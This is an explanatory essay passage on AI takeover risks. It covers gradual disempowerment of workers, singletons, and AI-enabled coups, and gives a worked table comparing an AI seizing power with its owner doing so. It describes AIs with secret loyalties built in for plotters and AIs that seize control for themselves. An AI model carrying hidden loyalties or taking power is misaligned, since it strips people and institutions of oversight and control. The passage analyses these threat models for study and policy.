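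*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose their influence even if no AI tried to take it. Companies now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and workers spend their wages, so the economy produces a lot of what they want. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their wealth to lobby for rules that helped them replace more people.

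For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its designer intends isn't enough. A factory's AI might dismiss the last human workers because the owners asked it to cut costs, and a minister's AI might recommend tax breaks for factories because the minister asked for growth. Both AIs would be aligned with the people giving the orders, but the workers would have lost their incomes and much of their bargaining power.

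How far this would go is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans lose power. Progress might be interrupted if millions of people who had lost their jobs could still vote, or if failing institutions could no longer keep chip factories supplied. Institutions can also outlast the conditions that created them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still is one even though its government now gets a great deal of money from oil. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police and army.

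A singleton could stop this kind of competition, which is one of Bostrom's arguments for having one. But it would need human workers and soldiers even less than competing governments would, so our welfare would depend entirely on its goals.

### Power for an AI or for its owner

An AI that takes control for its own purposes is a different danger from a few people who take control by using AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the second. The likeliest plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, according to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report. It describes three ways in which AI could help them:

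- They could replace officials and soldiers with AIs that are loyal only to them.
- They could build secret loyalties into AIs that other people rely on.
- They could keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves.

Coups have often failed because people refused to take part. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI army that always obeyed its commander would not have refused.

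Aligning a superintelligence with its owner reduces the danger that it will seize power for itself but increases the danger that its owner will use it to seize power. Suppose that there is only one superintelligence, that it will seize power for itself if it doesn't obey its owner, and that if it does obey, there is a 20 percent chance that its owner will use it to seize power.

| Chance that the AI obeys its owner | AI takes power | Owner takes power | Either |
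|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 28% |

In this example, better alignment makes the world much safer overall but makes a human takeover nine times as likely. An AI that obeyed its owner only within the law could reduce both risks, provided the owner couldn't remove that limit or rewrite the law.

Having many systems protects us from an ambitious owner only if the systems have different owners. Twenty models owned by one company give its chief executive as much power as one model with the same total ability. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several other parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers.

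This last measure should work better against a planted loyalty than against an accidental flaw, because a plotter at one company can't easily change another company's model, while a weakness in the standard training methods could affect every supplier. It works less well if the plotter heads the government that buys the systems. The suppliers would then have to be willing to refuse an order, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted to use its models for mass surveillance.
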